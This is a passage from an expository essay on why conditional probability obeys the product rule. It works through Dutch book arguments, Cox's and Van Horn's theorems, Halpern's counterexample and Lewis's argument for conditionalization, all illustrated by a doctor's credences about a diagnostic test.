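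Suppose the doctor's price for a bet on a positive result is 0.107, and her price for a bet on illness together with a positive result is 0.008. But for the called-off bet on illness her price is 0.10, not 0.075. An opponent who knows her prices, and may choose which side of each bet she takes, offers her three transactions. She buys the called-off bet for 0.10. She sells him a bet on "ill and positive" for 0.008. She also buys a bet that pays 0.10 if the result is positive, which costs her a tenth of 0.107, or 0.0107. Each is fair by her own prices. Her gains and losses are:

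| | Ill and positive | Healthy and positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the called-off bet | +0.9000 | −0.1000 | 0 |
| Sells the bet on "ill and positive" | −0.9920 | +0.0080 | +0.0080 |
| Buys the bet paying 0.10 on a positive result | +0.0893 | +0.0893 | −0.0107 |
| Total | −0.0027 | −0.0027 | −0.0027 |

She loses 0.0027 whatever happens, which is £2.70 if the bets are for £1,000. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*, and they call prices *coherent* if nobody can make one against them.

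The general case takes a line of algebra. Let s be her price for a bet on E, r her price for a bet on "H and E", and q her price for the called-off bet on H. If she makes the same three transactions, with the third bet paying q, the totals in all three columns come to

r − q × s

If q is too high, this is negative and she is sure to lose. If q is too low, the opponent reverses all three transactions, and she loses what she would have gained. She is safe from this scheme only if r = q × s, which is the product rule.

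Her prices are inconsistent even if no opponent ever exploits them. Suppose she buys the called-off bet together with the bet that pays 0.10 on a positive result. If the patient is ill and tests positive, the two bets pay 0.90 and 0.10, for a total of 1. If the patient is healthy and tests positive, they pay −0.10 and 0.10, for a total of 0. If the result is negative, both pay 0. The pair therefore pays exactly what a bet on "ill and positive" pays, yet by her own prices the pair is worth 0.0107 and the single bet 0.008.

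The betting argument provides an answer to someone who accepts the axioms for ordinary credences but would use squared shares as conditional ones. She would price the called-off bet at 0.0065 and be sure to lose 0.0073. A person whose prices were the average answers about Mars and the space agencies in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues would be sure to lose far more, about 0.22 (0.43 − 0.45 × 0.46).

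The argument would not favor the product rule if an opponent could also exploit every set of prices that obeys it. *Bayesianism, Conditional Probability and Laplace Law of Succession in Quantum Mechanics* (2021) includes the other half of the case, that prices which satisfy the axioms of probability are coherent. If the bettor's prices satisfy the axioms, and each possible outcome is weighted by her own probability for it, then every bet has an average gain of zero, and so does any finite collection of bets. A collection that lost money in every outcome would have an average gain below zero, so no such collection exists.

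Coherence does not determine which price she should correct. She could lower her price for the called-off bet to 0.075, or keep it at 0.10 and raise her price for "ill and positive" to 0.0107. As Swinburne points out, coherence even permits a person who has seen the sun rise countless times to give a probability of 0.99 to its never rising again, provided that her other probabilities are consistent with it.

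### Prices and credences

The derivation first assumes that a person's prices express her credences, but they might not, for ordinary reasons. The patient might pay £15 for a ticket worth £1,000 if she is ill, even though her credence that she is ill is only 0.01, because the extra money would matter more to her if she were ill and had to pay for treatment. The doctor might refuse a bet at her own price because the person offering it seems to have seen the result.

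De Finetti had a philosophical motive for using prices. In a passage that *Some philosophical reflections on de Finetti's thought* quotes, he calls a notion "only a word without meaning" until we know how to verify statements in which it occurs. Betting gave him a way to verify statements about probability. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* cites several philosophers who object to the operationalism and behaviourism in this approach, which identify a belief with the procedure for measuring it or with the behaviour it produces. If credences simply are prices, the first assumption is true by definition, but the theorem is then about prices, and we learn little from it about confidence. Bayes's weaker claim seems more defensible. He holds that value is a *measure* of probability, and that a person who values a ticket only for its chance of paying will value it in proportion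 to that chance.

De Finetti also requires the doctor to name one price at which she would both buy and sell. Many people would quote a lower price for buying and a higher one for selling. A doctor who pays no more than 0.05 for the called-off bet, and sells it for no less than 0.12, is safe from the scheme in the table. Shafer mentions a theory of imprecise probabilities that the statistician Peter Walley developed from such ideas. The product rule still constrains a doctor who quotes two prices for this bet. If her other two prices stay exact, she is sure to lose by offering to buy above 8/107 or sell below it, so the ratio must lie between her buying and selling prices.

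### Adding up the bets

The derivation next assumes that bets keep their value when combined. The third bet in the table costs 0.0107 only because a bet for a tenth of the prize is assumed to be worth a tenth of the price, and the total matters only if three transactions that are fair separately are also fair together. Neither assumption is obvious for large sums. A doctor with savings of £5,000 might sell one £1,000 bet at her usual price but want much more than five times that price to sell five.

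Small stakes reduce the problem, and Swinburne notes that some versions of the argument measure gains by their value to the person instead of in money. It is still a substantial assumption that the values of bets add. Bayes relied on it to obtain the addition axiom in the proof of his first proposition, where he adds the values of tickets on three mutually exclusive events to get the value of a ticket that pays if any of them happens. Someone who doubts that credences add will also doubt that ticket values do.

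The assumption is less controversial when the argument concerns only the product rule. The person who proposed squared shares had already accepted that unconditional credences add up. The called-off bet also involves no new kind of payment. Buying it at price q has the same result as receiving 1 if the patient is ill and tests positive, and paying q if the patient tests positive. The combination is worth 0.008 − q × 0.107 at the doctor's ordinary prices, which is zero when q is 8/107. She can therefore work out the price of a called-off bet without any attitude to conditional probability.

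The derivation also assumes that the price someone would pay for a called-off bet equals her conditional credence in Ramsey's sense, which is her confidence on a supposition. There is a reason to expect the two numbers to agree. A called-off bet can win or lose money only if the test is positive, so in deciding what to pay she can ignore all other possibilities, which is much the same as supposing them false. She might still report a confidence of 0.10 on the supposition that the test is positive and pay only 0.075 for the bet. She would break no rule of betting, but she would have to explain why a bet that matters only if the test is positive is worth less to her than her confidence on that supposition suggests.

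The link holds only for some suppositions. A bet that somebody other than Oswald killed Kennedy, called off if Oswald did it, is not a bet on what would have happened if Oswald had not shot him. And if a person is certain that a die is loaded, she is certain that a bet conditional on the die being fair will be called off. She can set any price for that bet without risk, so her price cannot measure Sprenger's probability of 1/36 for two sixes.

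De Finetti took conditional probability to mean the price of a called-off bet. Unlike Kolmogorov's definition, this one does not rely on the ratio, since one can describe a called-off bet and ask someone to price it without mentioning the ratio. That the price should equal the ratio is then a result about coherent prices, which a person's prices can violate, as the doctor's price of 0.10 does.

### One moment only

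All the bets in the table take place before anyone sees the test result. De Moivre's gambler buys the second ticket after the first event, at a price that the rules of the game fix in advance. No such rules fix what the doctor will think later. De Finetti priced everything at one moment, which made the order of events irrelevant. The ratio in Proposition 5 therefore holds for the doctor's present price for a called-off bet on illness, whether or not Bayes's argument about the news is sound.

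But this result does not limit the price she sets after the test. After a positive test she can still jump to 0.9, and her prices will be coherent both before and after. Swinburne likewise concludes that sure-loss arguments in general constrain at most the judgments a person makes at a given time. An argument that connects the doctor's called-off price this morning to her ordinary price this afternoon needs further premises, even if it also uses bets.

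### Whether the bets rely on imagined repetition

A sceptic might suspect that calling a price fair always tacitly assumes a long-run average over many repetitions of the same bet. Some defences of fair prices do rely on such averages. An insurer, for example, can say that a premium is fair because claims and premiums balance over thousands of policies.

De Finetti's derivation, by contrast, uses one patient, one test and three bets, and the doctor loses the same amount in every column of the table. If she lost in some columns and gained in others, the opponent would need to know how often each came up before he could call her prices bad. Because she loses in all of them, he doesn't need to know how frequent or probable they are, or whether they are equally possible, only that exactly one of them will turn out to be true.

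Bayes's Proposition 4 involves repetition, since the clinic tests a new patient every day until one is positive. The proof uses this repetition only to leave the holder with a ticket worth £x after a negative result. If she got a refund of £x instead, the equation would still be x = 8 + 0.893x, and the ticket would be a called-off bet on a single patient.

The betting argument concerns only how the doctor's prices must fit together once she has them, and she may well get them from records of other patients. A frequentist might object that a price for a single case has no basis unless it comes from a series, but that objection is about where the prices come from.

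Repeated trials enter de Finetti's theory later, as something to have credences about. *Bayesianism, Conditional Probability and Laplace Law of Succession in Quantum Mechanics* follows this order. It begins with conditional bets, treats an ordinary bet as one whose condition is certain to hold, and turns to frequencies only after connecting coherent prices with the axioms. In a series of coin tosses that could go on forever, the tosses are *exchangeable* for a person if her credence in any list of results depends only on how many heads and tails it contains, not their order. De Finetti proved that her credences then match those of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown chance p of landing heads and has a prior over p. Her credence in a particular list with k heads in n tosses is the average of p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), weighted by that prior. If she conditions on a long run of tosses,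 her credence in heads on the next toss will usually move close to the observed frequency. This explains why frequencies guide belief without defining probability as a frequency, but only for a person who already regards the order of the tosses as irrelevant.

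## Deriving the product rule from conditions on reasoning

The betting argument measures credences by prices and assumes that the values of bets add. Several other derivations don't involve money, but start from conditions that conditional credences ought to meet and prove that only the ratio P(A and B)/P(B) meets them. The algebra is sound in most of these proofs, so a doubter has to look for a condition to reject.

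### Two short proofs

Suppose the doctor's ordinary credences satisfy the axioms, and she now wants a credence in each possibility on the supposition that the test is positive. She wants these credences to be zero outside the positive cells and to add up to 1 within them. She also wants the positive cells to keep their old ratio. She must then multiply both cells by the same number k, so

0.008k + 0.099k = 1

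and k = 1/0.107. Her credence in illness on this supposition is 0.008/0.107, or 0.075. For any B with a credence above zero, the multiplier is 1/P(B), and P(A|B) = P(A and B)/P(B).

Few people would object to the total of 1. The doubter objects to *ratio preservation*, the condition that possibilities within B keep their relative credences. Squaring the shares violates this condition, because the ratio of 8 to 99 becomes 64 to 9,801. Imaging, a rule that moves the credence of each excluded possibility to the remaining one that most resembles it, also violates it. Given a total of 1, ratio preservation and the ratio formula imply each other, so the proof identifies what a doubter must deny but gives no reason to accept it.

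Another proof starts from a seemingly weaker condition, that P(A|B) depends only on P(A and B) and P(B). This condition implies that if the doctor has equal credence in two propositions within B, she must also have equal credence in them on the supposition of B. The other assumptions are that conditional credences are never negative, that they add up for mutually exclusive propositions, and that P(B|B) = 1.

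We can apply this to the doctor by adding a fair lottery with 99 tickets that has nothing to do with her patient. Her credence of 0.099 in "healthy and positive" divides into 99 equal parts of 0.001, one for each ticket that might win. Because the parts are equal, each has the same conditional credence t, given a positive result. Her credence of 0.008 in "ill and positive" equals her credence in "healthy and positive, and one of the first eight tickets wins", so her conditional credence in illness is 8t. Her conditional credences in illness and health must sum to 1, so 8t + 99t = 1, and her conditional credence in illness is 8/107.

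The general proof is similar. If one can divide B into n equally credible parts, for any n, then a proposition that takes up m of them has a credence of m/n given B. If a proposition's share of B is not a fraction, one can find propositions with fractional shares above and below it, as close to it as one likes, so its credence given B can have only one value.

The lottery is essential. In the doctor's original four cells, no two different propositions have the same credence, so even squared shares satisfy the requirement to treat equals equally. With the lottery added, squared shares violate it, because they give 0.0065 to illness and 0.080 to "healthy, and one of the first eight tickets wins", although the doctor's initial credence in each of these together with a positive result was 0.008.

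The 99 tickets are equal only in the doctor's credence, and she uses them as a measuring scale, not as a list of ways of being ill. This answers a sceptic who might complain that equal tickets are cases after all. A more promising objection is that P(A|B) depends on more than two numbers. Someone who favours imaging thinks it also depends on which possibilities resemble which.

### Cox's theorem

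Both proofs assume the addition axiom. In 1946, Richard Cox tried to derive that too. Halpern reports in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* that Cox wanted to begin with notions "independent of the notion of ensemble", where an ensemble is a collection of cases.

Let A|C stand for the *plausibility* of A to someone who takes C as true. Plausibilities need not lie between 0 and 1, or add up to anything. Cox assumed that:

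1. Plausibilities are real numbers.
2. The plausibility of not-A given C depends only on the plausibility of A given C.
3. The plausibility of "A and B" given C depends only on the plausibility of B given C and the plausibility of A given "B and C".

The third assumption states that (A and B)|C = F(A|(B and C), B|C) for some function F. In the product rule, F is multiplication, but Cox required only that F be smooth. In Jaynes's version, in the chapter *The Quantitative Rules* (1994), F is continuous and increases when either input increases, unless the other input represents impossibility.

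Jaynes defends the third assumption by describing how someone might decide that A and B are both true. She can first decide whether B is true and then, having accepted B, decide whether A is. If B is false, the plausibility of A no longer matters. The separate plausibilities of A and B are not enough. The next person you meet may quite plausibly have a blue left eye, and quite plausibly a brown right eye, but hardly both. Four plausibilities might be relevant, and there are eleven ways to choose two or more of them. Jaynes reports that Myron Tribus checked all eleven and that only two avoid absurd results in extreme cases: Cox's choice and the same choice with A and B exchanged.

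Now take three propositions, A, B and C. Let z be the plausibility of C, y that of B given C, and x that of A given both. One can combine A with B first and then bring in C, or combine B with C first and then bring in A. Since "(A and B) and C" is the same proposition as "A and (B and C)", the results must agree:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Mathematicians call such a function *associative*. Averaging, for example, is not associative. If x, y and z are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, averaging x and y first gives 0.4, while averaging y and z first gives 0.55.

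One can see roughly how this leads to multiplication by building a scale. Choose a plausibility u somewhere between impossibility and certainty, and label it 1/2. Label F(u, u) 1/4, label the result of combining that with u again 1/8, and so on. Because F is associative, the result depends only on how many u's go into it. Combining m of them with n of them gives m + n, and the labels multiply. A plausibility that yields u when combined with itself gets the label √(1/2), and continuing in this way fills in the gaps. If w(x) is the label of x, then

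w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y)

and so w((A and B)|C) = w(A|(B and C)) × w(B|C), which is the product rule. Cox's own proof differentiates the equation instead and takes about a page. Jaynes mentions another, by János Aczél, that manages without derivatives but takes eleven.

The label 1/2 was arbitrary. If we had labelled u 1/3 instead, every label would have been raised to the same power, and the labels would still multiply. The assumption about "not" limits this choice. Cox proved that for some positive number m, the mth powers of the labels for A and not-A add to 1. Jaynes calls these powers probabilities. They obey the addition rule as well as the product rule, and a proposition that is exactly as plausible as its negation has probability 1/2.

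Using probabilities rather than some other labels is still a convention. If the doctor reported the square of every credence, her numbers would obey the product rule, since 0.8² × 0.01² = 0.008², though it would then be their square roots that added up. If she reported odds, she would need a different F. For odds of x and y it is

F(x, y) = xy / (1 + x + y)

The odds of a positive result if the patient is ill are 4 to 1, and the odds of illness are 1 to 99. With x = 4 and y = 1/99, the formula gives odds of 1 to 124, or a probability of 0.008. Cox's theorem therefore allows other formulas, but it implies that, under his assumptions, one can translate any acceptable system into probabilities that obey the product rule.

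If a doctor uses ordinary unconditional credences but squared shares as conditional ones, no translation makes her beliefs fit together. She gives "ill and positive" a credence of 0.008, but gives illness only 0.0065 on the supposition of a positive result. If she became certain of a positive result and her conditional credence in illness stayed the same, her credence in "ill and positive" would also be 0.0065. Jaynes's condition that F increases with its inputs requires the conjunction to be less plausible when she is less certain of a positive result, but she gives it the higher value of 0.008.

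### What the conditions take for granted

Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, follows Jaynes in tracing the rules of probability to "requirements of internal consistency". *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) presents these rules as the only consistent extension of logic to partial truths, up to a constant exponent. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) is more guarded, and says that nobody has formalized inductive reasoning in a way everyone accepts.

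Associativity is a fair example of a consistency requirement, since a person who breaks it gives two answers to one question. Other assumptions require more than consistency. Suppose someone thinks a conjunction is as plausible as its less plausible part, so F(x, y) is the smaller of x and y. This rule is associative and continuous, and it gives "ill and positive" a plausibility of 0.01, the smaller of 0.8 and 0.01. *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) allows this rule because it requires only that F never decrease. It derives *possibility theory* from the rule, and in that theory "A or B" is as plausible as the more plausible of the two.

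Jaynes's stricter condition excludes the rule, because raising 0.8 to 0.9 would leave the result at 0.01. If the doctor finds a positive result more plausible than 0.01, the rule forces her to assign 0.01 to illness given a positive result, so testing positive can't change how plausible she finds illness. This is a good reason to side with Jaynes, but it rests on a judgment about what evidence should do, and someone who always used the smaller number would not be contradicting herself.

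The use of real numbers is also open to challenge, because it implies that for any two propositions, either one is more plausible than the other or they are equally plausible. But a person may have no view on whether a landing on Mars by 2050 is more plausible than life on one of Jupiter's moons. Glenn Shafer rejects this assumption and the ones about "not" and "and". The philosopher Mark Colyvan objects that the theorem presupposes that every proposition is either true or false.

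### Halpern's counterexample

Cox's assumptions may not be enough to establish his conclusion. Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, pointed out that the argument for associativity covers only values of x, y and z that occur together for one series of propositions A, B and C, but the proof needs the equation to hold for all values. If there are finitely many possibilities, only finitely many combinations of values occur.

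Halpern's example has twelve possibilities in four groups of three. Within each group, the three possibilities have the weights in the table. He also multiplies the weights in the second, third and fourth groups by 10⁴, 10⁸ and 10¹⁸, to keep the groups from interfering with one another. Conditional beliefs are ordinary ratios of weights, except that when the condition includes the whole of the fourth group, the first possibility in that group counts as 3 − δ and the second as 2 + δ, where δ is a tiny number.

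| Weights in the group | First, given the first two | First two, given all three | First, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, F must turn the two middle numbers into the last one. The result of combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 then depends on which pair is combined first. Combining the first two gives 3/11 by the top row, and combining that with 11/19 gives 3/19 by the third row. Combining the last two gives 5/19 by the second row, and combining 3/5 with that gives (3 − δ)/19 by the bottom row. So F is not associative, and no relabelling can turn these beliefs into probabilities. Yet Halpern proves that some F fits all the beliefs, is infinitely differentiable, and increases with both inputs. The person who holds the beliefs never gets two answers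 to one question, because the three values never occur together in a single series.

The example damages Cox's proof of the product rule more than the rule itself. The beliefs differ from ordinary probabilities only by a tiny amount, and Halpern conjectures that all beliefs that meet Cox's conditions are close to probabilities in some sense. De Finetti's argument also still works. In the bottom row, the price of the called-off bet is 3/5 and the price of a bet on its condition is 5/19. Their product is 3/19, but the price of a bet on both is (3 − δ)/19, so an opponent can make this person lose δ/19 of the stake for certain. Halpern does not suggest giving up probability, which he says has many other justifications.

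### Repairs to the proof

Jeff Paris published a rigorous version of Cox's theorem in 1994. He added the assumption that for any three values between 0 and 1, some series of propositions has plausibilities as close to them as one likes. Halpern finds this assumption unnatural. It also requires infinitely many possibilities, so the theorem doesn't even cover a roll of two dice, as Terenin and Draper (2015) complain in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*.

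One could instead assume that F is associative for all values. Halpern had accused Cox of overlooking the need for this, but later acknowledged that Cox had assumed it explicitly in 1946. Halpern doubts that the assumption helps. Any associative F that is smooth enough is multiplication on some scale, regardless of whose beliefs it describes, so the assumption contains most of the conclusion. The proof also needs similar equations for "not". It is hard to see why a rule for combining beliefs should satisfy an equation at values that nobody's beliefs take.

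Halpern is more sympathetic to requiring one F for every subject a person might think about, or to adding tosses of a fair coin to the possibilities. The coin serves the same purpose as the lottery in the doctor's case. Someone who adds the coin tosses must have beliefs about events that never interested her, and cannot have only, say, ten grades of belief.

Terenin and Draper require that if the theory can describe something, it can also describe two copies of it, with F combining the plausibilities for the two copies. In Halpern's example, one can then take 3/5 from one copy of the twelve possibilities, 5/11 from a second and 11/19 from a third. The three values now occur together, so both orders of combining them must give the same result, and the counterexample fails. The proof covers dice as well as infinite sets.

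They find it "deeply interesting" that repeated events, the central idea of the frequency theory, can do this. Nobody counts how often anything happens in the copies, and three copies are enough to block the counterexample, though a sceptic may still feel that counting has returned. The axiom assumes that the copies have no bearing on one another, which is natural for dice. It is hard to say, though, what a second, independent copy of the question of whether quantum mechanics is true would be.

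There is a much shorter repair. Dupré and Tipler, in *The Cox Theorem Unknowns and Plausible Value*, argue that it should make no difference whether people state plausibilities on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 50. They conclude that multiplying the first input of F by a number k must multiply the result by k. Since certainty is 1 and F(1, y) = y,

F(x, y) = x × F(1, y) = xy

Halpern's F does not have this property. The proof needs no continuity or associativity, but the assumption is strong. It means that halving the plausibility of A given B always halves the plausibility of "A and B", which is a large part of the product rule. The assumption that a tenth of a prize is worth a tenth of the price had a similar role in the betting argument.

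### Van Horn's theorem

In his guide to Cox's theorem, *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (2003), the computer scientist Kevin Van Horn noted how much people had argued over the theorem's requirements. He replaced those requirements in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017). His new theorem does not assume that plausibilities are numbers, or that there is any function for "and" or "not".

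Van Horn starts from propositional logic, the logic of sentences joined by "and", "or" and "not". In this logic, whether a conclusion follows from a premise depends on the two of them alone. He asks for a measure of plausibility that works the same way, so any background knowledge has to go into the premise. It must meet four requirements, each of which preserves a feature of ordinary logic:

1. Replacing the premise by a logically equivalent one changes nothing, and neither does replacing the conclusion by one that is equivalent to it given the premise.
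2. Introducing a new symbol as an abbreviation changes nothing for conclusions that don't use the symbol.
3. Adding a consistent premise that has no symbols in common with the rest changes nothing.
4. If, given the premise, A implies B but B does not imply A, then B is more plausible than A.

Given the premise that at least one of the sentences "It is raining in Lima" and "It is raining in Oslo" is true, how plausible is the first?

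A *truth assignment* specifies, for each sentence, whether it is true or false. The premise allows three of the four assignments for two sentences. We can write a for rain in both cities, b for rain in Lima only, and c for rain in Oslo only. By the rule about abbreviations, introducing these symbols changes nothing. Given the premise, exactly one of a, b and c is true, and "It is raining in Lima" is equivalent to "a or b".

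We can now reverse the definitions, treating a, b and c as the basic symbols and "It is raining in Lima" as an abbreviation for "a or b". Once we drop the abbreviations for the two cities, the question is how plausible "a or b" is, given that exactly one of a, b and c is true. This question doesn't mention rain, and any other problem in which the premise allows three assignments and the conclusion is true in two of them reduces to it and must get the same answer.

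The requirement about irrelevant premises makes two out of three cases equivalent to four out of six, because an unrelated premise with two possible assignments doubles both numbers. Plausibility therefore depends only on the fraction. The last requirement makes a conclusion more plausible when its fraction is larger. Without it, one could satisfy the other three requirements by labelling every conclusion only "true", "false" or "unknown".

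Van Horn proves in general that plausibilities correspond, in the same order, to the fractions from 0 to 1:

P(A|X) = (assignments that satisfy both A and X) / (assignments that satisfy X)

The product rule follows. Given the premise, the probability of rain in Lima is 2/3. Given the premise and rain in Lima, the probability of rain in Oslo is 1/2. The probability of rain in both, given the premise, is 1/3, which equals 1/2 × 2/3 because the number of assignments with rain in Lima cancels, as the 107 people did in the group of a thousand.

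So counting follows from the requirements, although none of them involves it. Van Horn presents the theorem as vindicating Laplace's definition of probability in terms of equally possible cases, with the troublesome words "equally possible" removed. He also thinks Halpern's counterexample does not apply to it, because the counterexample relies on different measures of plausibility for different subjects and he uses one measure for all of them.

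This may please the sceptic more than the Bayesian, since it suggests that reasoning from a premise is a matter of counting possibilities. However, the cases get equal weights because of the rule about abbreviations, which lets a defined symbol, such as a, take the place of a basic one, and that rule is open to question. Anyone who thinks that rain in both cities differs from rain in Lima only, in some relevant way not stated in the premise, will reject it. Van Horn would tell them to add the difference to the premise. He acknowledges that one consequence of his requirements is close in spirit to the *principle of insufficient reason*, by which we should treat possibilities as equally probable if we have no reason to favour one.

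### Learning from experience

Equal weights have the awkward consequence that past draws from an urn may not affect the probability of the next one. Suppose someone puts each ball back after drawing it, and we have a sentence for each draw, such as "The first ball is white". If no premise connects the sentences, then after two white balls there are two possible assignments for the third draw, one with white and one with black. The probability of white is therefore 1/2, and it is still 1/2 after a million white balls.

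The philosopher Rudolf Carnap rejected this measure in his work on logical probability. To adopt it, he wrote, would be "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". The measure he proposed instead gives a probability of 11/12 that the next ball is white after ten white ones. It breaks Van Horn's requirement about irrelevant premises, because it makes the earlier draws relevant to the next even though the sentences describing them share no symbols.

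Van Horn replies that Carnap left something out of the premise. We expect past draws to be informative because we believe they come from the same urn, and a premise can include that belief. Let the urn hold two balls, numbered 1 and 2, and let the premise be that zero, one or two of them are white. If just one is white, it is ball 1. Each draw picks one ball or the other. After two white draws, the assignments are:

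| White balls in the urn | Assignments that fit the two draws | Of these, third ball also white |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 9 |

The probability of a third white ball is now 9/10, up from 1/2 before any draws, so experience does make a difference. Every assignment has the same weight, but the rows contain different numbers of assignments, which makes the probabilities unequal. Van Horn uses the same method, with many more hypotheses and hidden states, to approximate Carnap's own measure as closely as one likes.

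If the premise instead allows either ball to be the white one, the middle row doubles to 4 and 2, and the probability becomes 10/12, or 5/6. The two ways of dividing Laplace's cases gave the same pair of answers, 9/10 and 5/6. The theorem does not determine which is correct, but it changes the disagreement from one about which cases are equally possible to one about what the premise should include.

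Even details that seem irrelevant can matter. Van Horn gives the example of three boxes with two drawers each. One box has two gold coins, one has two silver coins, and one has a coin of each kind. You open the first drawer of the second box and find gold. The probability that its other coin is also gold is 2/3, because the premise covers all three boxes. If the second box has two gold coins, there are four ways to arrange the coins in the others, and if it has one of each, there are only two. The other coin is therefore gold in four of the six possible arrangements. If you considered only the second box, you would count one case for gold and one for silver, and get 1/2.

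Unlike the boxes, the doctor's patient does not come with a full description. To obtain the doctor's credences, we could imagine 1,000 hidden states, exactly one of which is actual, with the patient ill and the test positive in 8 of them, the patient healthy and the test positive in 99, and so on. But if the doctor's 0.01 is a judgment not derived from any list of cases, these states are as artificial as the loaded die's 21 equal cases and give it no further support. Van Horn raises the possibility that some background knowledge consists of "mere *propensities*" for things to go together, which no premise captures, and leaves the question open.

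The essay *Probability theory does not extend logic*, on the website Meaningness, argues that Cox's theorem is limited to propositional logic, which cannot express relations among objects. Van Horn's theorem has the same scope. One can still describe a finite group by writing a separate sentence about each member, and Van Horn treats some infinite cases as limits of finite ones.

Carnap's and Van Horn's measures both obey the product rule, so the rule holds whichever of them is right about learning. Van Horn, however, derives it by counting equally weighted assignments. Someone who rejects the equal weights can still say that the same cancellation works for unequal ones, but this relies on additivity and the ratio formula, which Van Horn meant to derive.

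### Insufficient reason and the old credences

Alexander Dukhovny's *Conditional Probability formula as a consequence of the Insufficient Reason Principle* (2025) explicitly uses the principle of insufficient reason. He starts from a common mathematical version of the principle, which is to choose the probabilities with the greatest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly they are spread. He then replaces entropy with a more general quantity that compares new probabilities with a given starting point.

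For the doctor, let x be the credence in illness given a positive result. The starting point is her old credences in the two positive cells, 0.008 and 0.099. Dukhovny's quantity is then

q(x) = −x ln(x/0.008) − (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/0.099)

where ln is the natural logarithm. It comes to −2.28 if x is 0.01, −2.23 if x is 0.075, and −2.88 if x is 0.5. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the maximum is where x is to 1 − x as 0.008 is to 0.099, so x is 8/107. The same calculation gives P(A and B)/P(B) for any A and B.

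Dukhovny does not treat the two cells as equally probable, although the title suggests that an indifference principle has returned. Equal starting weights would have put the maximum at x = 1/2, whatever the doctor's credences were. He holds that when the old probabilities are known, they must be the starting point. Under the principle, the doctor should then depart from them as little as possible while making the new credences add up to 1.

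How far one set of credences departs from another depends on the measure. With Dukhovny's logarithmic measure, the smallest departure keeps the ratio of 8 to 99. If the doctor instead added up the squares of the changes in the two cells, the smallest departure would raise both cells by 0.4465 and put her credence in illness at about 0.45. So the proof needs a reason to prefer the logarithmic measure, and someone who doubts that the old ratio should be kept will want a reason other than that the measure keeps it.

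## Why new credences should equal old conditional ones

The arguments from bets and from conditions on reasoning concern the credences a person holds at one time, so they do not settle what the doctor should believe after she sees a positive result. The philosopher Ian Hacking drew attention to this gap in 1967. Howson (1993) explains in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* that if the credences she holds in the afternoon, after the result, obey the axioms, nobody can make a Dutch book against them, however she arrived at them.

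Defenders of conditioning have therefore turned to her morning plan for the afternoon. She holds that plan at the same time as her morning credences, so the two can conflict.

### Selling back the called-off bet

The best-known argument against planning to do anything but condition comes from Lewis (1999), in *Why conditionalize?*. He wrote it in 1972 as a course handout, and another philosopher, Paul Teller, published it with acknowledgement the following year. Suppose the doctor plans to move to 0.05 if the test is positive, and an opponent knows this. Using bets on illness that pay £1,000, he can take three steps:

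1. In the morning he sells her a called-off bet on illness, which lapses if the result is negative. Her fair price is £74.77.
2. He also sells her a bet that pays £24.77 if the result is positive. Her credence in a positive result is 0.107, so she pays £2.65.
3. If the result is positive, he buys a bet on illness from her in the afternoon, at her new price of £50.

| | Ill and positive | Healthy and positive | Negative |
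|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the called-off bet | +£925.23 | −£74.77 | 0 |
| Buys the bet on a positive result | +£22.12 | +£22.12 | −£2.65 |
| Sells a bet on illness in the afternoon | −£950.00 | +£50.00 | 0 |
| Total | −£2.65 | −£2.65 | −£2.65 |

She loses £2.65 whatever happens, or about 0.0027 of the prize. In general, the loss as a share of the prize is

P(E) × (P_old(H|E) − P_new(H))

If she plans to move to a credence above 0.0748, the opponent reverses all the transactions. If she plans to condition, her afternoon price will be £74.77. An afternoon bet on illness then has the same outcome as a called-off bet at her morning price, and coherent morning prices rule out a sure loss.

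Lewis's own version leaves out the second bet. The doctor then loses £24.77 if the result is positive and nothing if it is negative, which Lewis calls "a risk of loss uncompensated by any chance of gain". The second bet spreads this loss over all the outcomes.

Lewis thought the bets exposed a contradiction. Buying the called-off bet in the morning has the same result as waiting and then paying £74.77 for a bet on illness if the test is positive. The doctor's morning credences make that price fair, but her plan treats it as £24.77 too high, so she values the same transaction in two different ways. People could refuse to bet with an opponent who offered these bets, so Lewis did not think fear of meeting one was the reason they should condition.

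The argument also applies to rules that serious people have proposed. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1989), in *Against Conditionalization*, give an example from Carnap. Suppose that m of the s objects observed so far have some property, and that the property had probability w before any observations. Carnap's formula for the probability that the next object has it is

(m + λw) / (s + λ)

where λ determines how much weight the starting probability keeps. He suggested that √s might be a good value for λ. Let w be 1/4, and suppose two of the first four objects have the property, so λ is 2. The probability that the fifth has it is 2.5/6, or 0.417, and the probability that the sixth has it, given that the fifth does, is 3.5/7, or 0.5. But once someone has observed the fifth, λ rises to √5, and the probability for the sixth is 0.492. A person who follows this rule can therefore lose about 0.0034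 of the prize for certain.

### Why all of the evidence

Lewis's bets require a list of full descriptions of what the doctor might learn, exactly one of which will be true. He published his handout partly because readers of Teller's article wondered why the argument supports conditioning on everything one learns and nothing else.

In the litmus example, "the paper turns red" does not determine the person's new credence that the liquid is acidic, because she may also smell ammonium hydroxide. To exploit her, an opponent needs a single later price to set against her price for the called-off bet, and here there are at least two later prices. He must therefore bet on a fuller description that includes the smell. If he bets on something that he will learn but she won't, he may well win her money, but he would be profiting from his greater knowledge, and her loss would not show that she was irrational.

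Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, argues that the theorems about sure loss fail unless exactly one item on the list is true, and the way a person gets her evidence can violate this requirement. The standard arguments also assume that whatever she becomes certain of is true. Michael Rescorla noticed this assumption and found a betting argument that doesn't need it, and Pettigrew (2020) extended the repair to an argument from accuracy.

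### Plans and predictions

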